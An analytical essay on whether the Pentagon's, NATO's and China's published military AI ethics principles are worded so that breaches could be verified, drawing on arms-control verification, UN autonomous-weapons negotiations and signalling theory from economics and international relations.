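# Can Published Military AI Ethics Principles Be Verified, or Do They Mainly Signal Legitimacy?

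## The published principles and what it means to verify one

Military AI ethics principles are short public statements about how armed forces should build and use artificial intelligence. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) published five in 2020. NATO published six in 2021, and China set out its views in papers to a United Nations weapons convention in 2021 and 2022. None of these statements carries a penalty for violations. This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether anyone can find out if the principles are kept, and whether they change what these bodies do.

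Military AI includes much more than weapons that select their own targets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon project dating from 2017 that detects and identifies objects in images and video. By February 2026, the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI across its branches. Those that GAO examined included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

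### Three sets of documents

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the Pentagon's five AI ethics principles by memorandum in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, had spent 15 months drafting them and consulting industry, universities and the public. According to the Department of Defense press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, AI is to be responsible (people use judgment and answer for the system), equitable (developers work to reduce bias), traceable (staff understand the system and can audit it), reliable (testers check it for a defined use) and governable (operators can shut it off). All five principles apply both in and outside combat.

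A Secretary's memorandum is internal policy. Congress did not enact this one, and a later Secretary can replace it. The release bases the principles on older and firmer sources: the Constitution, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces, the law of war and existing treaties. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles in a second memorandum, which added six areas of work called the Responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told the public broadcaster NPR that this document is also a memo and "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Even the Pentagon's more formal rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is policy and not statute. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft bill that would write the directive's central requirement and review process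 into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

In October 2021, NATO allies endorsed six Principles of Responsible Use as part of an AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, the list is nearly the same as the American one. The strategy is not a treaty, and NATO states in it that the principles "do not affect or supersede existing obligations". NATO calls them a "baseline" for allies, some of which already had national principles. Since most of the alliance's military equipment belongs to its members, putting the principles into practice depends mainly on national forces. In the revised strategy of 2024, NATO kept all six and added that allied test facilities need to be able to determine whether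 an application can be used in line with them.

China instead submitted a position paper on military AI in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states have banned blinding lasers and restricted landmines. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, quoted China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, calling it the country's first proposal on the subject. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists it among the conference's working papers. Delegations use working papers to share ideas, and these papers don't bind anyone, including the states that submit them.

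The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eight headings, running from strategic security to international cooperation, but no numbered list of principles. Its best-defined demand is that weapon systems stay under human control. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), from August, sorts autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. A November paper, China (2022), concerns the ethics of AI in general and hardly mentions war, although China Daily (2022) reported that China submitted it to the same convention's annual meeting. In a working paper of November 2025, China (2025) again cited the 2021 paper and the one on ethics as its proposals for regulating military AI.

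The three sets of principles differ in who is supposed to act. The American text says what "the Department will" do or what its personnel will do, and NATO's text refers to "Allies and NATO". China's papers say what "countries" or "governments" "need to" or "should" do. They can fairly be read as accepting the standard for China too, and the November 2022 paper says that its points draw on China's "own policies and practices". But the papers advise all states and don't give orders to the People's Liberation Army, and in the August 2022 paper China leaves each country to choose its own measures for the weapons it considers acceptable. Someone checking the Pentagon could start by comparing its projects with its principles, while someone checking China would first have to find out whether any order inside the Chinese military has the same content as the diplomatic text. This difference isn't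 evidence of bad faith, since China's papers were written for a negotiation and the American memorandum was written for staff.

### Verification, and three things it is not

Verifying a principle means establishing whether the body that made the promise kept it, using evidence that body does not wholly control. The term belongs to arms control, where it has a technical literature that includes *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and the research centre VERTIC. The strongest example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants. A United Nations report on verification described its arrangements as the most far-reaching that any disarmament agreement had had until then. The AI principles came with no comparable arrangements.

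The most important words in this definition are "does not wholly control." A Pentagon spokesperson's statement that operators can shut off every AI system in service is some evidence, but the Pentagon alone chose it. A test report from a laboratory with no stake in the project is better evidence, and so are records that an auditor selected. Requiring total independence would be too strict, because nearly everything outsiders learn about a military passes through that military at some point.

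Verification also differs from monitoring, enforcement and constraint. If the promise is that operators can deactivate a system that misbehaves, monitoring means gathering information over time, such as a log of each malfunction and what the operator did about it. Verification means comparing that log with the promise and reaching a finding, and a log can be kept for years before anyone does this. Enforcement means acting on a bad finding, for example by canceling the contract or pulling the system from service. GAO has some power to verify but none to enforce. It can report a shortfall and recommend a remedy, but in October 2026 it had to ask Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to carry out its earlier recommendations.

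Constraint is different because it is causal. A principle constrains a body when it makes that body act differently than it otherwise would have. No one can observe how the Pentagon would have acted without its five principles, so claims about constraint always rest on inference.

A principle can be verifiable without adding any constraint. NATO's lawfulness principle commits the allies to follow international humanitarian law, the body of treaty and custom that protects civilians and limits the means of war. If an inspector checked the legal review of a new targeting system and found it in order, that would verify that the allies had kept their commitment. But that law already bound them before NATO published the principle in 2021, so the inspector would have reached the same finding without it. The strategy states that the principles are based on existing ethical, legal and policy commitments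 under which NATO "has historically operated".

A principle can also change behavior without leaving a record that an inspector could use. For example, an engineer who takes the American principle about "judgment and care" seriously might run another week of tests before handing over a model, without telling anyone. Czyz's account gives some reason to think this happens in practice. Czyz told NPR that the people building AI tools at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important, even though the tenets were not rules. But this is testimony about attitudes, and people can hold such attitudes for a long time without changing their practice.

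Sceptics see the principles mainly as legitimacy signals, statements whose chief effect is on how others see the body that makes them. A failed attempt at verification does not prove them right, because a principle can guide an engineer's work even if outsiders cannot confirm it. A successful attempt does not prove them wrong either, because the safest promise to publish is one the body was already keeping.

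### Who would be checking

A body's own leaders have the best access to evidence. The 2021 memorandum went to senior Pentagon officials, the heads of the combatant commands and the directors of defence agencies, all of whom can call for test results and classified files that no outsider will see. But they depend on reports from below. GAO describes the Pentagon's approach as "federated", meaning that a central office writes the guidance and the services and agencies carry it out, partly according to maturity levels they assess themselves. If the team that built a system also writes the only account of how it behaves, the Secretary is not much better placed than an outsider to check that account. In 2022 GAO found that even the Pentagon's baseline inventory of AI activities left out the classified ones.

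Legislatures and the public have access to different information. Congress can demand documents and commission audits. GAO conducted its 2026 review because a Senate committee report called for it. NPR described the result as a rare look inside, but it was also a narrow one, based on a survey of officials on ten projects. The public gets the published version of such audits, plus press releases, journalism and whatever the Pentagon puts on its websites.

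The Pentagon can remove that last source when it chooses. In the autumn of 2026 its Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The rules on AI did not change, but Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's online leadership page now named two officials and no other positions, where earlier versions had listed more. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. Knowing who holds a post tells the public little about whether a system is traceable or reliable, but it tells them whom to ask, which matters because the first American principle is about people remaining responsible.

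Rival states can verify the least. They can read the published texts, watch exercises, examine captured equipment and spy, but they often can't learn what they most want to know from the equipment. Some weapons can operate fully autonomously but remain semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The article's example is the Altius, a drone from the American arms maker Anduril. The drone can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. An adversary who recovered one from a battlefield would learn what it can do, but would have to take the operating procedure on trust. Other observers must also do so to a degree, since their source is the head of the company that sells the drone. The Pentagon has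 not said outright whether it fields fully autonomous offensive weapons; Just Security infers from the wording of the directive, and from the absence of reports to the contrary, that it does not.

The Pentagon had these audiences in mind from the start. In its memorandum, the Department of Defense (2021) spoke of building confidence with "end-users, warfighters, and the American public". Schmidt welcomed the principles in 2020, saying their adoption demonstrated American commitment to ethics "to countries around the world". Foreign governments were thus among the intended readers, and they have the least means of checking whether the commitment is real.

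### What each kind of evidence can show

The wording of a principle determines whether even someone with full access could demonstrate a breach, but it cannot show whether breaches occur. Rules, offices and tests are evidence that someone has been made responsible for putting a general statement into practice. For example, the Pentagon's 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular organisations. Assigning the work does not show that any weapon has changed. Audits provide some evidence of this because auditors ask about particular projects, but they see only a sample and often have to rely on officials' answers.

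The most informative evidence of whether a principle constrains a body is how that body acts when keeping the principle requires giving up speed, money or military advantage. A promise to do what the body already wants to do is never tested this way. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, was one such test. Signalling theory, from economics and international relations, explains why a promise that is hard to fake is more informative than one that is easy to make. Research on ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible while practice stays the same, suggests what to look for when the promise was easy to make.

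Voluntary pledges in other fields give a rough idea of how often organisations keep unenforced promises, which is a sensible starting point before looking at any one military. Work on verification between states deals with the problem a rival government faces, particularly how much one side could learn about the other's software if both agreed to inspections.

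## Which principles are worded so that a breach could be shown

If a principle's wording does not establish what would count as a breach, an inspector could read every file in the Pentagon and still be unable to show one. Five questions help to sort the clauses: who must act, what they must do, what an observer would see if they did it, how much is enough, and when it must be done.

A hypothetical rule might read: "Before delivery, the programme manager will show that the off switch stops the drone within five seconds in 99 of 100 trials." A reader can answer all five questions from this wording, and anyone who watches the trials can tell whether the manager kept the rule. If the rule were instead "The service will take care with its drones", the reader could answer only the first question.

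The table applies the questions to the Department of Defense's five principles, NATO's six, and the main commitments in two Chinese papers. One paper came from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2021, and China submitted the other to the UN weapons convention in August 2022. "Yes" means that the answer is in the clause itself. "Partly" means that a reader has to infer the answer or look for it in another text. Some of these answers are debatable. The last column gives the clearest breach that an inspector with full access could show.

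| Clause | Who | What | Visible sign | Threshold | By when | Breach an inspector could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: responsible | partly | partly | no | no | no | Almost none |
| Pentagon: equitable | yes | partly | partly | no | no | No steps against bias at all |
| Pentagon: traceable | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | No documentation to audit |
| Pentagon: reliable | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | No written use, or no tests |
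| Pentagon: governable | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | No way to switch the system off |
| NATO: lawfulness | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | A use that breaks existing law |
| NATO: responsibility and accountability | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | Nobody can say who is responsible |
| NATO: explainability and traceability | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | No review mechanism at any level |
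| NATO: reliability | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | No defined use, or no tests |
| NATO: governability | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | No means of stepping in |
| NATO: bias mitigation | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | No steps against bias at all |
| NATO: risk assessment (not one of the six) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | Deployment without an assessment |
| China: human control | partly | partly | partly | no | yes | A weapon with no human role at all |
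| China: human suspension at any time | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes | No attempt to provide a means of suspension |
| China: compliance with the law of war | partly | yes | partly | yes | no | A new weapon that breaks existing law |
| China: accountability mechanism and training | partly | yes | yes | no | no | No mechanism, or no training |
| China: steady improvement in security and reliability | partly | partly | no | no | no | Almost none |
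| China: no pursuit of absolute military advantage | partly | no | no | no | no | None |

No clause gets a yes in every column. The threshold column is the emptiest. Only the two clauses on obeying the law have a full answer there, and that answer comes from law that already bound the same states. Where the principles go beyond existing law, they seldom include a threshold for how much is enough. An inspector could therefore show that a document is missing or that nobody ran a test, but would struggle to show that an organization met a requirement badly.

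### From "judgment and care" to the off switch

The weakest American clause is the first: "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care." Suppose an analyst approves a target twenty seconds after the software flags it. The clause doesn't help an inspector decide whether twenty seconds was enough. The care will look appropriate if the strike hits a missile launcher and inappropriate if it hits a clinic, but that judges the result of the strike rather than the care taken. NATO uses the same phrase and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply", which is a small improvement because an inspector can ask who is responsible for a given system and see whether anyone can answer.

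The Pentagon promises "deliberate steps" on bias and NATO promises "proactive steps", so a single training session would arguably satisfy either commitment. NATO gives an inspector a better idea of where to look, because its strategy mentions data sets and, further down, biases based on traits such as gender and ethnicity.

A breach of the reliability clauses would be much easier to show. The Pentagon promises "explicit, well-defined uses" for its AI, and testing within those uses throughout a system's life. An inspector can ask for the written statement of use and for test records from development, deployment and each later update. But the clause sets no pass mark, so a system that failed every test would still have been "subject to testing". The clause also includes the word "assurance", which implies that someone was satisfied with the system, but it doesn't specify who. NATO's version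 refers to "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which could supply a pass mark where they exist.

Governability comes closest to being testable with a yes or no. The Pentagon's version requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour, and an inspector can ask an operator to switch one off. But the clause covers only the ability, so an operator who watched a drone misbehave for an hour and did nothing would not have broken it. It also sets no time limit and does not specify the conditions in which deactivation must work. A drone that stops on command over a test range may not stop once an enemy jams its radio link. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, is better on this point. Under it, states should be able to deactivate such a weapon "in a timely manner" or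 build in a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism. NATO mentions deactivation only as an example of the steps a user might take, so a milder intervention could also satisfy its clause.

NATO's most precisely worded promise comes a few lines below its six principles, where it states that it "will conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments prior to deploying AI capabilities". This specifies who must act, what they must do, what document they must produce and by when. The only thing missing is a standard for "appropriate". However, the promise commits NATO as an organisation and not the allies, who own most of the equipment.

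China's commitments vary even more in how easily a breach could be shown. The demand that countries "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" concerns a motive that no state will admit to having. Countries must also "keep improving" the security and reliability of their AI, but they can always point to some improvement. The required accountability mechanism and operator training would leave documents, but China sets no date for either.

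It is harder to judge whether a breach of the human control principle could be shown. China's 2021 paper requires such control of "relevant weapon systems", and a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, used nearly the same words in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The 2021 paper doesn't specify which systems are relevant or what the person in control does. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), finds China's position closer to supervision, where a person watches and can step in, than to a rule that a person must approve each attack. Suspension is easier to test, because a person either can or cannot halt the weapon. China's 2021 paper asked only for "efforts" to ensure this, but its 2022 paper dropped that qualifier and described acceptable weapons as ones that people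 can suspend "at any time".

### China's unacceptable weapons

China also proposed a ban in the 2022 paper, and here it did set a threshold. It gave five basic characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon starts, nobody can stop it.
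4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

In the paragraph after its list, China suggests a ban only for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The list itself leaves some doubt, because China describes it as "not limited to" these features, which could mean that others might also make a weapon unacceptable. Mako reads the list as requiring all five, and finds that China kept this threshold through the expert group's 2025 sessions. China's *Working paper* (2025), from that November, neither repeated nor amended the features.

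If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, it is hard to name a planned weapon that it would cover. A weapon that killed regardless of target would endanger its own side, and existing law already forbids it. Few commanders would order equipment that they cannot stop and that acquires abilities they did not expect. A manufacturer could also exempt a weapon that had all five characteristics by adding a stop command.

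A drone that searches for enemy radars, attacks the first one it finds and cannot be recalled after launch would fit neither of the two categories China proposed for autonomous weapons. It has the first three features of the banned category, but the ban would not apply because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. It also doesn't meet China's terms for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it.

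A narrow ban can be worth having. China's model is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before such weapons were common on battlefields. But that protocol depends on one feature, a design meant to blind people permanently, while China's proposed ban requires five at once. A Chinese paper from 2018 used nearly the same five features to define all lethal autonomous weapons. Lawfare argued that banning only such weapons could be a symbol that implicitly legitimises the rest. China's position improved in one respect in 2022, when it accepted that autonomous weapons without all five features also need regulation.

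The UN group's definition is far wider. In the December 2025 draft, a lethal autonomous weapon is one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text with a definition, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group works by consensus, so China could have blocked the text but did not. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function. This closes a loophole, since a maker can relabel a weapon's purpose more easily than it can remove an ability. Meeting the UN definition does not make a weapon illegal, whereas China's five features define what it would ban. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs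 said in October 2025 that it would support negotiating a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", after agreement on definitions and scope.

### A testable version of "traceable"

The Pentagon's traceability principle gives an inspector more to check than most because it requires methodologies, data sources, design procedure and documentation to be auditable. The inspector would still have other questions to answer about any particular system, such as software that marks possible targets in drone video for an analyst.

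Engineers already have definitions of traceability. An international software standard, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), describes it as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between items such as requirements and tests. A breach can't be shown under this definition unless a minimum degree is set. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability more practically as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

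There is also guidance on what to record. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers development and testing, operation, the behaviour of users, and audits. GAO's own framework for AI, as *From Principles to Practice* (2024) describes it, adds the results of monitoring and any corrective action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for logs that reveal tampering and that authorised parties can check. Put together, these could turn the principle into something like this:

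> Before the software enters service, and every six months afterwards, the programme manager will give an inspector from outside the programme the sources of the training data, the test results for each version of the model and each type of target, a record of faults and repairs, and a tamper-evident log of every detection. The log will include the image, the model version, the settings, and the analyst's name and decision. The inspector will draw 100 detections at random. The team will then have five working days to show, for each one, which version produced it, which data that version was trained on, which tests it went through, and who acted on the result. The programme fails if the team cannot do this for all 100.

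The numbers are choices, but they are definite enough for engineers to dispute. If 3% of the log entries were defective, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If only 1% were defective, that would happen 37% of the time, so a service that wanted to detect rarer defects would need a larger sample.

*Key Considerations* warns that an adversary could use the audit interface to learn how an algorithm works and attack it. This worry about secrecy is fair, and it justifies classifying the log and giving the inspector a security clearance, but it doesn't justify going without a log.

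The more serious problem is that the new rule is narrower than the Pentagon's principle, which also requires staff to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". Under the new rule, a team could pass every inspection even if nobody on it understood why the model mistakes tractors for launchers.

### The case for vague wording

One reason to defend vague principles is that a precise rule can be met on paper without serving its purpose. The law of war also relies on open-ended standards. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No treaty states how many civilian deaths are excessive, but commanders still apply the rule, often with a legal adviser at hand, and so do judges. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying the Bosnian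 Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. A fixed number would be easier to check, but it would permit needless deaths below the limit.

Precise rules also date quickly. If the Pentagon had listed in 2020 exactly what to log for image recognition, the list would miss much of what matters in the agentic software it uses now. For such software, the *Singapore Consensus* recommends recording the tools called, the plans rejected and how retrieved information affected decisions. The word "traceable" covers these records without needing an amendment.

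People can also use a precise rule to work out how to evade it. Adding a stop command, for example, would take a weapon out of China's ban, and a manager could evade the rule on target recognition by calling the software a video search tool.

These are good arguments, but they don't require every part of a principle to be vague. The UN group's December 2025 draft sets an open standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and backs it with limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. An inspector can check these limits, while the open standard covers cases that nobody foresaw. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep this level of detail.

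By August 2026 the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats had the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation removed, along with human review of targets that an AI system had picked, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). This Xinhua report relays a Washington Post account based on documents and three unnamed people. The Americans may have had legal objections to the phrasing. Still, reliability is one of the Pentagon's own five principles, and American diplomats seem to have been less willing to accept the word in a text that could lead to a treaty.

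A vague standard is defensible only if someone has the authority to interpret it. Proportionality is workable because legal advisers, military courts and sometimes international judges decide what it means in particular cases, and later decisions can build on theirs. The UN text has no such interpreter yet. On the final day, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning the attack have themselves determined. Türkiye then said that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. Both readings went into the record, but no court or committee has the job of deciding whether other states must share them. Such a body is unlikely soon. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia rejected the word "negotiate",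 according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

The published principles have the same gap. In 2020 the Pentagon made its Joint AI Center the "focal point for coordinating implementation", which is different from ruling on whether a programme showed appropriate care. NATO allows for review at alliance level, national level or both, so two allies could reach different answers about the same system. NATO's 2024 strategy asks test facilities to judge compliance but gives them no measure of "appropriate". China lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. Mako notes that compliance with the existing law depends mainly on states assessing themselves.

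Bodies other than courts could interpret the principles. If a Pentagon office ruled in writing that twenty seconds was too short for approving a certain kind of target, the next inspector could use that ruling to judge whether personnel had exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

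## When a published promise carries information

A military can publish a promise to test its AI carefully whether or not it plans to do so. Readers can't see its intentions, so they learn something from the promise only if a military that planned to skip the tests would have been less likely to publish it. Signalling theory is about when this condition holds. It started in economics, with the problem of hiring strangers, and political scientists later applied it to the threats and promises states make to one another.

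### Signals that only some senders can afford

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell more productive applicants from less productive ones. Some workers produce 2 units of value and the rest produce 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education, y, and 1 to everyone else. That education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2.

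If y is 1.5, the productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would spend 1.5 for the same gain. Only the productive workers study, so the employer's guess about them is right. Any y between 1 and 2 has this effect. Spence assumed that the education taught nothing useful for the job, so it sorted the workers only because it cost them different amounts.

The same reasoning applies to a military that wants to look responsible. Let B be the benefit of looking responsible, such as public trust, easier recruitment of engineers, or allies who are more willing to share data. Let c_R be what a signal costs a sincere sender, and c_I what it costs an insincere one. The signal separates them only if

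> c_R < B < c_I

A sincere sender then gains by sending the signal, and an insincere sender would lose by copying it. Suppose B is 10. If the signal costs the sincere military 6 and the insincere one 15, only the sincere one will send it, so the public can tell them apart. If it costs both of them 0.1, as printing a list of principles might, both will send it and the public learns nothing. The same is true if it costs both of them 6. The public can therefore learn from a difference in cost, but not from a high cost that both are willing to pay.

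Publishing test results can be easier for a military that already tests its targeting software, because it has the engineers, the schedule and the results. It risks little beyond some embarrassment, while a military that skips tests would have to start testing or forge the data.

Real militaries vary more than a two-type model allows, so most signals are only partly informative. Suppose half of all militaries are sincere, and every sincere one publishes principles. If 90% of the insincere ones also publish, seeing a military's principles should raise a reader's estimate of the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If only 20% of the insincere ones publish, the estimate should rise to 83%.

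A signal can also stop working when it becomes easier to produce. Investors and employers used to be able to take a good written pitch as evidence that its writer knew the subject and had made an effort. Generative AI makes such a pitch much easier to write, according to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, which examines how this affects the people who have to judge the writer's expertise. The same can happen to ethics paperwork. A detailed risk assessment, like the one NATO promises before it deploys AI, used to be evidence that someone had spent weeks on it, but a language model can now draft one in minutes.

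### What free words can convey

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an online labour platform where workers could mark themselves, at no cost, as available for 30 or more hours a week. At first, employers sent more invitations to workers who did so. Over time, 88.6% of workers marked themselves as available however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed to have less time.

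Game theorists call a promise cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by making or breaking it. Cheap talk can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender will not report the exact truth, but can credibly report a range in which it lies.

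Their standard example can be applied to a defence ministry that knows how reliable its drone software is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The ministry wants parliament to believe that the software is 0.1 better than it is, but no more, since it doesn't want parliament to send useless drones to war. Parliament can't trust an exact figure, because the ministry would always add a little. The most detailed report parliament can believe is whether reliability is above or below 0.3.

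The cutoff is 0.3 because a ministry whose software is at exactly that level has no reason to prefer either report. Parliament's best guess is 0.15 if it hears "below" and 0.65 if it hears "above", and the ministry would like it to believe 0.4, which is midway between the two. A ministry with worse software prefers to report "below", and one with better software prefers "above", so both tell the truth. If the ministry wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, parliament could not believe any report.

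Vague principles look a little like these coarse reports. A phrase such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could come from a military that shares some of its readers' interests and can't credibly be more exact. It could equally come from a military with nothing to report, so the vagueness is poor evidence of either good or bad faith.

Crawford and Sobel also showed that free messages carry more information when the sender and receiver want more similar things. Different readers can therefore learn different amounts from the same list of principles. When the Pentagon asks for documentation, it has good reason to mean it, and a contractor who wants to sell it software has good reason to believe it. NATO allies whose troops fight side by side want each other's drones to recognise friendly vehicles. A rival state has much less in common with the sender and should learn least.

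Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that statements can inform even rivals when making them carries no direct penalty. A threat changes how other states see the state making it, and they may respond in ways the threatening state won't like, for example by arming. A state that makes a threat anyway shows that it cares about the issue. This argument is harder to apply to ethics principles, because they are meant to reassure. An aggressive state has little reason to avoid sounding peaceful, and may gain more from sounding that way than a peaceful state would. A promise of human control does carry some risk of this kind, since an enemy might conclude that it can stop the state's drones by jamming their radio link. But none of the published texts is specific enough to help an enemy much.

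### Four ways to pay for a promise

A sender can make a promise more credible by attaching a cost to it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described how leaders can either sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these possibilities gives four mechanisms.

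Quek tested them on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that one country had threatened war unless another left a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to "extremely costly". Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | Example | Average rating at cost 0, 2 and 10 |
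|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a nuclear base abroad | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters will remember | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Running that base every year | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the money | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

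Small costs added no credibility unless the sender could recover them. Quek thinks a small payment may suggest the sender was unwilling to pay more. Cheap talk was also more credible than strict theory would predict. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the people who read about a free threat found it credible.

These results call for some caution. Ratings of the threat that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across its four versions, so wording alone changed ratings by more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments. The participants were also ordinary adults judging a threat of war between unnamed countries, which is very different from officials judging a promise about software.

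Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They count public policy statements and commitments to test AI models as tied hands, and large investments in test facilities as sunk costs. They count long-term verification of AI systems as an instalment cost, and more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, as a reducible cost. A military pays extra to build an interpretable model, and presumably recovers some of the money if it actually inspects the model, because it will find faults sooner.

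In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, meaning that they never send a costly signal and then fail to act. Fearon admitted that this is puzzling, since real leaders sometimes do bluff. Slantchev (2005) offered one explanation in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning a war, and when one act does both, leaders can gain by bluffing.

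Up-front costs have a more basic weakness when they are meant to reassure. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They found that sunk costs fail because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. Suppose trust is worth 10 to a sincere military and 30 to an insincere one, which can secretly break its promises. The insincere military would then accept any up-front cost that the sincere one would.

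### Detection and penalty

Tied hands can work where sunk costs fail, because they change what the sender gains by cheating. A signal shows what the sender already wants, while a commitment makes it worthwhile for the sender to behave in a certain way, whatever it wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference, which scholars had often muddled.

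Whether a commitment holds depends on the chance of getting caught. If p is the probability that someone detects a breach, F is the penalty and S is what the body saves by cheating, then cheating doesn't pay when

> p × F > S

If skipping a round of tests saves 10 and the penalty for skipping it is 40, the promise deters cheating only when the chance of detection is above 25%. If that chance is 5%, the penalty must exceed 200.

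Detection rates for military AI may well be lower than that. If GAO had picked the ten projects in its 2026 review at random from the Pentagon's 378 counted uses of AI, and never missed a breach in the projects it reviewed, it would have had about a 2.6% chance of catching any particular breach. At that rate, a penalty would have to exceed 378 to outweigh a saving of 10, and GAO can't impose penalties.

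Good records give auditors more than one chance to catch a violation. If a skipped test leaves a gap in a permanent log, and there is an independent 5% chance each year that someone notices it, the cumulative chance of detection passes 25% in the sixth year (1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26). The Pentagon's traceability principle could therefore make its other principles easier to enforce, provided that the log is kept and read by someone other than its keeper.

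Patell and Guest show that when detection is certain, a penalty that matches the gain from breaking a promise is enough for sincere and insincere states alike to make the promise and keep it. Observers therefore learn nothing about whether a state is sincere, but they no longer need to know. This is the strongest reason to care more about checking than about sincerity.

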